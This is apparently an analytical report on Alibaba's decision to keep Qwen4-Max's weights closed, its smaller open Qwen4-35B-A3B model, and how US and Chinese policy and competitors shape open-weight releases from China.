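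Other set-ups are faster. The guide gives 304 output tokens per second for a single user when a small add-on predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. On a rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA reported more than 350 tokens per second per user, and more than 4,000 per second per GPU across all users. At 4,000, the $6 assumption gives about 42 cents per million tokens. Few organisations have enough work to keep such a rack busy, but a host can combine the requests of many customers.

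For most organisations, saving money is a weak reason to run a model of this size themselves. They are more likely to do it for control over their data and the model.

### What organisations lose

Suppose a Canadian hospital group wants a model to summarise long case histories but is not allowed to send patient records out of the country. It can run Qwen3.8-Max on its own servers or pay a host that keeps the data in Canada, but it can do neither with Qwen4-Max. Unless Alibaba serves Qwen4-Max from Canada, the group must either choose another model or remove everything that identifies patients before sending the records, which is hard to do reliably. The Virginia storage that Alibaba offered American customers of earlier models would not help, because the records would still leave Canada.

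A Canadian data centre run by Alibaba might satisfy the rule, but the hospital would then depend on Alibaba's terms. It would need to know how long Alibaba keeps prompts and answers, who can read them and whether Alibaba may train on them. It would also need to know whether it may use the answers to train its own model. A hospital that runs open weights on its own servers doesn't have to send its prompts to anyone, although the model's licence still applies.

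Open weights also let an organisation keep the version it has tested. If the hospital spent three months checking summaries against doctors' notes, it would not want the model to change afterwards. Alibaba's September update of Qwen3.8-Max did not change copies that had already been downloaded. API customers can sometimes choose a dated version, but only while the developer offers it.

Organisations also cannot fine-tune Qwen4-Max themselves, which would mean training the finished model further on their own examples. NVIDIA offers tools for doing this with Qwen3.8-Max, either by adjusting all the weights or by a less demanding method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. For example, a block of 8,000 by 8,000 weights contains 64 million numbers. LoRA might add one block of 8,000 by 16 and another of 16 by 8,000, which together contain 256,000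 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This makes training less demanding, but the full model must still fit in memory. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but the customer must hand over the training examples and can use only the methods the developer supports.

Researchers lose the chance to study how Qwen4-Max works internally. With the weights, they could record the numbers passing between layers while the model answers, change some of them and see how the answer changes. An API normally returns only text, and perhaps the probabilities of some tokens. Much of this research is possible on smaller models, and few university groups could afford to run one this large. But researchers cannot tell from a smaller Qwen4 model whether a behaviour appears only in the largest one.

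### What customers of hosts lose

A startup that can't afford eight B300s can still use Qwen3.8-Max through a host. NVIDIA names DeepInfra, DigitalOcean, Fireworks AI, Modal and OpenRouter as places to try it. NVIDIA doesn't list their prices, but Alibaba's launch price was $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. A busy host could probably charge less, depending on its costs and any licence fee it owes Alibaba.

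Hosts also compete on privacy. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that any provider can serve downloadable weights, including providers that keep no customer data. A customer who distrusts Alibaba, or whose own clients do, can use Alibaba's model without sending Alibaba any data. If one host raises its prices or has an outage, the customer can move to another that runs the same weights.

With Qwen4-Max, all of this depends on Alibaba. Ollama has a cloud service for models too big for a customer's computer, but it could offer Qwen4-Max only if Alibaba supplied the weights or agreed to let Ollama forward requests to it. If Ollama forwarded requests, Alibaba would still receive the prompts.

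Customers of hosts still have good alternatives. The August weights of Qwen3.8-Max remain available, though they handle only text and lack the September improvements. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Qwen4-Max on the Intelligence Index and has open weights. An organisation with a single data-centre GPU with 288 GB of memory can run the much smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose 8-bit weights take up about 186 GB.

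### How developers reacted

People who run Qwen at home mostly ignored Qwen4-Max. GYIBB's *Qwen4 Max Review (2026)*, a digest of online comments updated on 20 November, quotes a user who wrote, "I don't know absolutely anyone running Qwen Max". A YouTube commenter was waiting for a 27-billion-parameter version and called it "all that matters from Qwen for me". Another commenter, on the discussion site Lemmy, wanted a successor to Qwen's 35B-A3B model, and Alibaba released that successor two weeks later.

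The digest does not name these users, and it draws on only about 60 comments from people who chose to post. Still, their indifference is consistent with the hardware requirements. Users who did discuss Max wrote more about its benchmark scores and price. One reported launch discounts of 80% during the day and 92% at night, Beijing time, available until 25 November.

The clearest complaints came earlier in the year, when Alibaba closed other models. In a 2 April discussion of Qwen3.6-Plus on the technology forum Hacker News (2026), the user thegeomaster wrote that Alibaba seemed to have decided to close its "largest, best models". Another user, kgeist, listed earlier closed models and replied, "Nothing really changed so far." A third doubted that companies would keep spending millions of dollars on models they gave away.

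Some users were disappointed about more than access to one model. In the same Hacker News thread, *Qwen3.6-Plus*, one user promised to adopt the tools of any company that developed large models in the open, even if they were a year behind. Zetaphor replied to a similar complaint that Qwen was not the only Chinese lab and that the others remained committed to open releases. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lent support to that reply.

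In a May Hacker News discussion of kevinsimper's *Qwen3.7-Max* post, the user tekacs came closest to describing what customers of hosts lose. The user wished that Alibaba would let one of the big American cloud companies offer its closed models, so that developers could try them on real production work. Alibaba could do this for Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, by licensing the model privately to a cloud company. Customers could then keep their data away from Alibaba, but they still could not download the model or choose freely among hosts.

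## The smaller Qwen4 models Alibaba promised

Alibaba released the first downloadable Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026, eighteen days after launching Qwen4-Max. It came out on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models. It has the same basic design as Qwen4-Max at about a seventieth of the size, and it runs on a good home computer. Alibaba is not known to have announced the size or release date of a second downloadable Qwen4 model.

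### What Alibaba released

Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts text, images and video and outputs text. Its context window is 1,048,576 tokens. Alibaba released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

The model has none of the limits that Alibaba placed on the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max in August. Users can choose among three levels of reasoning effort or switch reasoning off. A low setting doesn't always save time, because it can cause more failures and retries on long agent tasks.

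Alibaba also sells access to the model. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists prices of 0.4 yuan (about six US cents) per million input tokens and 2.4 yuan (36 cents) per million output tokens. Cached input costs 0.02 yuan, a twenty-fifth of what Alibaba charges in China for Qwen4-Max. The Apache 2.0 license lets any host undercut these prices without paying Alibaba, which is competition Alibaba avoids on Qwen4-Max by keeping the weights closed.

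### Why a 35B model has 57 billion parameters

The "35B" in Qwen4-35B-A3B counts only the main language model. The n-gram embeddings add 20 billion parameters and a module that predicts several tokens at once adds 2 billion, so the Qwen model page on Hugging Face lists 57 billion. Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026), a Japanese guide to the release, also reports Hugging Face's count of 56 billion. Hugging Face puts the active parameters at about 3.8 billion per token, so the "A3B" is rounded down. Each layer has 256 experts, from which the router picks eight for each token, plus one expert that processes every token.

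An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Every language model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token in a table. N-gram embeddings do the same for short sequences. The model can look up an entry for "hot dog", for example, instead of using its layers to work out that the phrase means food.

These entries depend only on the most recent text, so software can fetch them before the layers need them, and the table can stay in ordinary memory. The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes this setup for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Software can't fetch experts early in the same way, because the router chooses them during the computation.

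When the Qwen team let the table cover more n-grams, the model kept getting better at predicting text, but its accuracy on tasks levelled off. The team still gave the small model a large table for its size, equal to 57% of the main parameters, compared with 41% in Flash-Next and 14% in Qwen4-Max. A large table suits home computers, which usually have far more disk space than memory.

The 2-billion-parameter module speeds up generation by predicting tokens ahead for the main model to check. With three tokens predicted at a time, Hugging Face measured a 22% speedup on an Apple M5 chip, according to Local Model Watch. The gain is probably modest because each predicted token may need different experts, which the computer also has to read from memory.

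### How the layers work

The model has 40 layers in ten groups of four, the same pattern as in Qwen4-Max. In each group, three layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet to compress the text read so far, and the fourth uses Qwen Sparse Attention to look up particular passages.

A Gated DeltaNet layer stores what it has read in a grid of numbers called the state, S. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the version in the earlier Qwen3.5. For each new token, the layer computes a key k, which works like an address, and a value v, which is the content to store there. It then updates the state in two steps:

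1. It fades the old contents: S ← gS, where g is between 0 and 1.
2. It looks up what the state already returns for the key, Sᵀk, and writes a correction: S ← S + βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ, where β is also between 0 and 1.

Suppose the state returns 10 for some key, the new value is 14 and β is 0.5. If we ignore fading, the error is 4 and the layer corrects half of it, so the next lookup returns 12. With β at 1, it would return 14. A simpler method that added each new value to the old one would return 24, which mixes outdated information with new.

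In the Qwen3.5 version, each state is a 128-by-128 grid of 16,384 numbers, and it stays that size whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory use grows with the text. However, a fixed state can't preserve the exact wording of a long document.

The sparse attention layers make up for this. *GateSight* (2026), a paper on saving memory in models of this type, describes how they work in Flash-Next. A small component called an indexer scores the earlier text in blocks of four tokens, and the layer attends only to the tokens the indexer selects. If the new model uses the same block size, a full context contains 262,144 blocks. Scoring them all still takes longer as the text grows, but it takes much less computation than full attention.

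The attention layers must store the keys and values for the whole text, since any passage could become relevant later. But only ten of the model's 40 layers use attention, so the keys and values take up roughly a quarter of the memory they would need if every layer used it.

Flash-Next and Qwen4-Max also widen the path between layers into four branches. The new model probably does too. Local Model Watch reports that it uses the Flash-Next architecture, but doesn't list the branches among its specifications.

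The Qwen team's results for Flash-Next suggest that the design saves a great deal of computing power. Flash-Next beat the older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on eight of 14 tests and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. It used about a third of the active parameters and a third of the training text, so training it took about a ninth of the computation. Better training data may explain part of the gain, because the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

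### How good it is

The new model is clearly better than Qwen3.8-27B, the previous favourite among people who run Qwen at home. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 25 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, five points more than the 27B model, 智东西 reported. It also won ten of the 12 comparisons Alibaba published.

Alibaba's comparison with Flash-Next, which has 125 billion main parameters, is more mixed. The new model beat Flash-Next on six of the 12 tests. The table includes Qwen4-Max's scores where available.

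| Test | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 25 | 28 | 43 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 61.8 | 58.7 | 75.7 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (software engineering) | 16.1 | 27.1 | – |
| HealthBench Professional (medical reasoning) | 47.4 | 34.8 | – |

The index score for Flash-Next comes from a Hacker News comment that Local Model Watch repeated without checking the original. Another commenter in the same discussion placed the new model between Qwen3.8-27B and Flash-Next, which is consistent with the score.

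According to Local Model Watch, Alibaba took four of the 12 sets of scores from Artificial Analysis and one from the company Mercor. The outcome against Flash-Next is known for four of these five tests. The new model lost on FrontierCode-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and APEX-Agents, and won on task automation. Alibaba does not credit outsiders for the scores behind the model's best-known wins, on DeepSWE and HealthBench.

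Alibaba's own results may still be right. DeepSWE and FrontierCode both cover software engineering but may reward different things. FrontierCode's standard is code that a project's maintainers would accept, and a small model might meet it less often than it produces working code. Still, the outside scores give little support to the headlines about a small model beating one with more than 100 billion parameters.

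智东西 reports that the model has the highest index score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. That record also depends on counting Flash-Next's n-gram embeddings. Flash-Next has a higher score and 125 billion main parameters, but the embeddings add 51 billion, which brings its total to 176 billion.

Qwen4-Max is much better than either model. It leads Qwen4-35B-A3B by 18 points on the index and by almost 14 on DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and the smaller model 21.2, but those scores come from versions 4.0 and 4.1 of the test, so the difference is only a rough guide. Qwen4-35B-A3B is not a substitute for the flagship on long, difficult agent work.

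The small model is cheap to use, however. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $0.55 per task, about a sixth of the cost with Qwen3.8-27B. That implies about $3.30 per task for the 27B model, nearly the same as for Qwen4-Max, which is many times larger. The 27B model apparently cost that much because it reasoned at such length.

智东西 also tried the model on two creative tasks. The model's 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle had a background with some depth, but the bird and bicycle looked flat. It then turned a news photograph of Nvidia's chief executive surrounded by reporters into a simple cartoon animation that kept the main people and the layout. These were single attempts, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the model is.

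### Running it at home

Alibaba gave early access to developers of software for running models locally, and most of the common inference engines supported the model on release day. 智东西 lists vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama, among others. Support in Apple's mlx-lm was still in progress, according to Local Model Watch, although other software for Apple chips already worked.

At 16 bits per weight, the main model's 35 billion parameters take up 70 GB, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. Quantization shrinks the main weights, and off-loading saves memory by moving the n-gram table onto the computer's solid-state drive.

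The company Unsloth, which makes tools for running and training models locally, published compressed versions of the model in Unsloth's *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF*. Its guide to running Qwen locally gives the memory that the weights need when the table stays on the drive:

| Version | Memory for weights |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 40.5 GB |
| 6-bit | 29.2–30.5 GB |
| 4-bit | 20.5–24.7 GB |
| 3-bit | 17.2–19.4 GB |
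| 2-bit | 11.9–16.1 GB |

The complete 8-bit download is 62.3 GB, and keeping the table on the drive saves nearly 22 GB of memory. Unsloth puts the table in a separate file and reads only the rows the model needs. If a computer has enough spare memory, Unsloth's software keeps the table in memory instead because that is faster.

Off-loading works far better for this table than for the experts of a huge model. Running a 4-bit Qwen4-Max from a drive would require reading up to 36 GB of weights per token. The small model would read only about 80 kilobytes per token from the table, even if it read a row of 2,048 one-byte numbers for each of its 40 layers.

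At exactly 3 bits each, 35 billion weights would take up about 13 GB. The 3-bit version's files are larger because quantized models usually keep some weights at higher precision, and because the files include the module for predicting several tokens.

The widely reported figure of 18 GB is also a minimum. Unsloth recommends its smallest 3-bit version for an 18 GB device, but only with a short context, and a 4-bit version for a 24 GB device. The computer also needs memory for the conversation, intermediate results and the part of the model that processes images. Most home machines therefore can't use the full million-token context window. A 3-bit copy will probably also perform somewhat worse than the benchmark scores suggest, because those scores are for the model as Alibaba released it.

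Early reports from individual users show impressive speeds. According to 智东西, one developer ran Unsloth's 4-bit version at 123.3 tokens per second on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With a second card, the speed was still 84.8 tokens per second at a context of 200,000 tokens. Another developer got 79.5 tokens per second on two old V100 data-centre cards. These results depend on the users' settings.

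The RTX 3090 figure is plausible. The speed of generating text is limited mainly by how fast the card can read weights from its memory, about 936 GB per second for an RTX 3090. A 4-bit dense model with 27 billion parameters has to read about 13.5 GB for each token, so it can't exceed about 70 tokens per second unless it predicts several tokens at once. The new model's 3.8 billion active parameters take up only about 1.9 GB at 4 bits, which would allow almost 500 tokens per second, though other work the card has to do keeps the real speed well below that.

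At 123 tokens per second, the model would take about 14 minutes to write as much as Qwen4-Max does in an average index task. Qwen4-Max would take six days to write that much when running from a home computer's drive.

Organisations can serve many people from one machine. According to a Japanese summary of the Qwen launch post, one NVIDIA H200 generated about 330 tokens per second for a single request. With 64 requests at once, it generated about 2,660 tokens per second in total, or 42 for each user.

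Users can also retrain the model. Hugging Face used reinforcement learning to teach it to sort security alerts, according to Local Model Watch. Out of 12 test tasks, the original model completed four, a version trained for 50 rounds completed six, and a version trained for 100 rounds completed three. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be chance, but anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the experiment with more tasks or stop the training earlier.

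### How much of the promise Alibaba has kept

The first release fits the Qwen team's November description of smaller models closely related to the flagship. It has the same pattern of layers and kind of lookup table as Qwen4-Max, and Alibaba says it trained both models for long office tasks and visual coding. Outsiders can check the architecture but not the training claim. The release's licence has none of the revenue thresholds that Alibaba set for Qwen3.8-Max.

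Alibaba promised several models, though, and has released one. On the day of the release it also published an 8-bit (FP8) version on Qwen's Hugging Face page, but this is the same model in a smaller file. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Qwen team says other open Qwen4 models are on the way. 凤凰网's notice of the release likewise calls Qwen4-35B-A3B the "first" small or medium-sized model in the series. Neither report gives sizes or release dates for the other models.

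Many developers had hoped for a 27-billion-parameter model. Some were already asking for one in the comments on the Qwen4-Max launch, according to 智东西. Alibaba had released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August, 11 days after launching Qwen3.8-Max. 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) describes that model as dense and able to run on a home graphics card once quantized.

Alibaba chose the 35B-A3B size instead, which it had already used for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. The new model is probably a good replacement for most home users, because it is faster than Qwen3.8-27B, costs less per task and scores higher on most tests. However, it needs somewhat more memory at the same precision. A dense Qwen4-27B could also be more capable, because it would use about seven times as many parameters for each token. Alibaba has neither announced such a model nor ruled one out.

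Competition may have influenced the timing. On 21 November, Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini, an open model of similar size. It matched Qwen3.8-27B on the index at about a sixth of the cost per task. Alibaba's new model came out less than two weeks later, scored five points higher than Inkling 2 Mini and cost slightly less to use. Alibaba had made its promise before Inkling 2 Mini came out, so competition from that model doesn't explain why Alibaba planned the release.

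The biggest uncertainty is how large an open Qwen4 model may be. In 钛媒体's account, Alibaba promised "medium" as well as small models, and 35 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) announced the release of Flash-Next on 26 August. With that model, Alibaba has already published the architecture at a larger size, so a finished Qwen4 model of about 125 billion parameters would be a natural next step, though Alibaba has not promised one.

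Such a model would matter most to organisations. Qwen4-35B-A3B gives home users much of what they wanted, but the best open Qwen4 model still scores 18 points below the closed one on the index. That is a problem for a hospital that can't send records to Alibaba, or for a hosting company that wants to sell a model close to the flagship. A 125-billion-parameter model could run on a single data-centre GPU, as Flash-Next does, and might close part of that gap.

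## What the decision means for open models from China

Alibaba's main Chinese rivals, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax, still publish the weights of their leading models. Alibaba's choices affect more developers than any rival's, because Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models. But most of those downloads are of small models, which Alibaba continues to release.

### Two forecasts

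Some observers expect Chinese developers seeking revenue to close their best models, the ones customers will pay most for. DeepLearning.AI took this view of Alibaba in a May article on Qwen3.7-Max, and a Hacker News commenter applied similar reasoning to the whole industry in April.

Others expect the state to force the change. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says people have speculated since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 that Beijing will eventually impose a more closed system. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be near.

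The opposite forecast is that competition will keep strong models open. Its clearest supporter is Ma Jihua, the telecom analyst who argued in August that an ecosystem of developers is worth more than API sales. Ma also told Zhang that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies away from scaling up closed systems with enormous computing power and toward efficient models that customers could run locally. Publishing the weights helped these models gain many users.

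Chan, an analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, makes a similar argument about Moonshot. A young company without enough chips to serve every customer can still gain influence if other companies run its model, and it can keep selling its own API and subscriptions. Chan thinks chip shortages make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers but don't fully explain why they do it.

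The two forecasts are less opposed than they look, because a company can publish weights and still charge large businesses for using them. Moonshot does this with Kimi K3, and Alibaba did it with Qwen3.8-Max.

### What other Chinese developers do

The table shows the latest leading language model from each of six developers. All dates are in 2026.

| Developer | Model | Weights | Licence | Date |
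|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Unconfirmed; custom for Kimi K3 | 4 November |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Open | Unconfirmed | October |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Open | Custom | 4 September |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | Open | Unconfirmed | By June |
| Tencent | Hy4 flash | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 16 November |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 12 November |

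The MiniMax entry rests on a Hugging Face listing from June, which shows a downloadable model with 427 billion parameters.

Sources disagree about when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. DeepLearning.AI gives 14 August, while Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, gives 4 September, possibly because Z.ai sold access for three weeks before publishing the weights. Global Times reported a GLM-5.3 release on 17 November, but people had already downloaded the model more than 400,000 times by September, so the November report was either about an update or mistaken.

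Tencent and Baidu are harder to classify. Global Times reports that Tencent's November model has 224 billion parameters and Baidu's has 280 billion, but doesn't say whether the weights are open. The word "flash" usually marks a lighter, cheaper model, so both developers may have better ones. Earlier in the year, an open-weight Tencent model was among the five most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models from many developers, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

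For now, the table supports the forecast that strong models will stay open. The four developers with confirmed open weights include Moonshot, whose best model outscores Qwen4-Max on the Intelligence Index. The forecast about revenue is partly right, though, because these companies are trying harder to make money. While continuing to publish weights, Moonshot introduced its revenue-sharing terms in July, and DeepSeek raised its API prices in August and began charging different rates at peak and off-peak times.

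Developers can also wait a short time after launch before releasing a model's weights. Until then, the developer is the only seller and can attract customers who may stay after other companies start hosting the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights within about two weeks of launch, and K3.1 Pro's at least 12 days after launch. Alibaba took ten days with Qwen3.8-Max, and Z.ai apparently took 21 with GLM-5.3.

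By 5 December, Qwen4-Max had been on general sale for 19 days, so the wait for its weights does not yet distinguish it from GLM-5.3. But this time Alibaba has not promised to publish them.

### How far Alibaba's case generalises

Among these companies, Alibaba changed course most clearly in 2026. It closed its top models in the spring, opened one in August and closed the next in November. The November decision is no better a basis for predicting a national trend than the August release was, since Alibaba itself changed course again three months after that release.

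The larger shift in 2025 was towards openness. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept most of their models closed, began releasing more of them openly that year. Companies can evidently change policy quickly in either direction, especially when a rival's open model is attracting developers.

Alibaba is unusual in having a large cloud business and its own chips and apps to promote, so it can earn money from a closed model in ways that Moonshot can't. If owning a cloud business is what matters, Tencent and Baidu would be the next to watch, since both sell cloud services. Tencent released an open-weight model in July, which is some evidence against the idea that cloud companies close their models, but it may not have been Tencent's best.

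Alibaba's decision shows that a company can keep its flagship closed and remain a major publisher of open weights. It also means developers cannot assume the next Max model will be downloadable. Evidence of a national trend would have to come from several companies, and it would be much stronger if Moonshot or DeepSeek kept two flagships in a row closed while facing the same competition as today.

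### How much others depend on Qwen

Qwen's lead in downloads is large on every available count, although the counts themselves vary a good deal.

| Period | What the figure covers | Qwen | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters | Over 750 million | Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2: over 500 million |
| To January 2026 | All Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to the Qwen team | 700 million | – |
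| 2026, to August | All Qwen models on Hugging Face | 2.045 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million |
| To August 2026 | All Qwen models on all platforms, according to Alibaba | Over 3 billion | – |

The 2025 figures come from Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), who counted downloads of recent models for up to a year after release. Chinese models made up more than 45% of the total. China Daily (2026) relayed the Qwen team's figure for January and reported that Qwen had passed Llama in cumulative downloads by October 2025.

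These numbers cannot form a single series, because Praas and colleagues counted more downloads for the small Qwen2.5 models in one year than the Qwen team claimed for the whole family since 2023. Totals from different sources are therefore not comparable, but comparisons within one source are unaffected, and Qwen leads in those.

Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads needs the same care, because sources disagree about the period it covers. Fortune (2026) reported it as the total for the past six months, while *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, calls it cumulative. The CCPIT article attributes the gap between Alibaba's figure and Hugging Face's to downloads from other sites, including Alibaba's own ModelScope. This is plausible, but outsiders have no independent count of those downloads.

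Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads is 47% higher than the 2.045 billion Hugging Face recorded, though The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* puts the difference at about a third. Even on the lower figure, Qwen had nearly five times as many downloads as Google and nine times as many as Meta, so it is still the most downloaded open-weight family.

The numbers of derivatives, which are models made from other models (for example by further training or compression), follow a similar pattern. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in August, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted on its own site. By the end of November, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

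Many of these derivatives probably have few users. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If Qwen derivatives follow the same pattern, about 24,000 of the 170,000 have reached 200. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, and Qwen's share of those still grew throughout 2025.

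### What downloads miss

Download counts measure requests for files, so an automated system that fetches the same model every night can add to the count each time. The counts also leave out use through an API and private copies within companies.

A reader of Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argued that download counts inflate Qwen's importance. The reader wrote that a single download of Moonshot's large K2 model by a cloud provider could represent far more use than thousands of hobbyists trying an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on their own computers. The reply was that downloads were imperfect but still one of the best measures available.

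Usage figures support the reader's objection. In July, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, but they came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, not Alibaba, Axios reported. In one week in late October, a DeepSeek model processed 33.6 trillion tokens there. Z.ai's GLM models accounted for more than 60% of the tokens processed by open-weight models in early November, according to figures from the data company Databricks reported by Global Times.

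OpenRouter's token counts include only requests sent through OpenRouter, so they exclude a Qwen model running on someone's laptop, just as Hugging Face's figures don't include API calls. Qwen seems to be the family that people most often download and modify, while other Chinese models handle more of the work that developers send through OpenRouter.

### Small models and large ones

Most downloads on Hugging Face are of models far smaller than Qwen4-Max. 腾讯科技 reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. These figures include small models that only sort text or recognise images, so they overstate how many people choose a tiny chatbot.

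Qwen's downloads follow the same pattern. The June listing on Hugging Face shows 5.01 million downloads for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while Qwen3.8-Max later had 978 in one month. Even if each download of Qwen3.8-Max represented a thousand times as much use, the smaller model would still be used far more.

Closing Qwen4-Max therefore has little direct effect on the use that made Qwen popular. It could affect the small models indirectly, since *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Qwen3.8-27B as distilled from the larger model. But Alibaba can distil Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, so the small models need not get worse.

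The effect is greater on companies that build on very large models. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models that American organisations published with more than 100 billion parameters were adapted from Chinese ones. Some were trained further, and others were compressed or adjusted for particular chips. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted models but no original model of that size.

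These companies lost only one option in November. They can turn to Moonshot or Z.ai, which now concentrate on large models, as do MiniMax and Xiaomi. Alibaba is unusual in publishing models of many sizes. If it stopped releasing small ones, the other Chinese developers would find them harder to replace than Max.

Academic researchers would also be affected. According to ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences.

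### Pressure from Beijing

Chinese policy supports open models but also contains reasons to restrict them. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech that listed four principles for AI. The first was openness, and the second called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster warns against treating the line on open source as a final decision, since Chinese law puts equal emphasis on development and security. On this reading, the government wants both and has not decided what to do when they conflict.

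Chinese officials were already discussing limits on overseas access to the country's top AI models. On 8 July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that they had discussed the idea with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which covered open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). Any limits might apply only to future models, and the government might never adopt them.

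Such limits would favour keeping weights closed. A company can block foreign customers from an API, but once it publishes weights, anyone in China can send a copy abroad. An effective ban on overseas access to a model would therefore mean not publishing its weights at all, even for Chinese users.

Alibaba took part in the July talks, but they probably do not explain its decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. It published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the following month and sells Qwen4-Max to foreign customers in dollars, neither of which would make sense if Beijing had told it to keep its best models in China. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November also suggests that no general ban was in force. Closed weights would make it easier for Alibaba to comply with a future rule, but there is no evidence that this was why it kept them closed.

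### Pressure from Washington

A new American export rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the launch of Qwen4-Max. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them, and the rule is meant to limit that.

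The rule makes it harder to train any large model, open or closed. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Strong open models would then come out less often, even if Moonshot released all of its models openly.

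The rule's effect on whether companies publish their weights is less certain. If Chan is right, a company with too few chips to serve its customers has more reason to publish weights and let others run the model. But a company that uses more of its scarce computing power to train a model may also be more anxious to recover the cost. Moonshot charges large hosts, so publishing can both let others run its model and bring in revenue. The rule probably makes companies in that position slightly more likely to publish.

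Alibaba has more alternatives. The first question on its November earnings call was about the American rule, and Eddie Wu pointed to the company's own chips, 凤凰网 reports. Alibaba has begun training the next generation of Qwen on them. Chinese developers had usually trained on foreign chips and used domestic ones only to run finished models. But Wu indicated that Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The rule came too late to explain the November launch by itself, though Alibaba may have expected it.

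Chinese companies also face American pressure over distillation. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

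People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official called it the main reason they had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

The accusations give developers no clear reason to open or close their weights. If American companies block distillation, Chinese models may improve more slowly whether or not their weights are public. An accused developer might hesitate to publish weights because outsiders could search them for signs of copying, but outsiders can also look for those signs in API responses. Moonshot, one of the accused developers, published K3.1 Pro eight weeks after the accusations.

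A ban on open weights in the United States would have mattered more than Alibaba's decision. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated one over the summer and decided against it. American companies therefore remain customers for Chinese open models and possible competitors to them.

### Who could fill a gap

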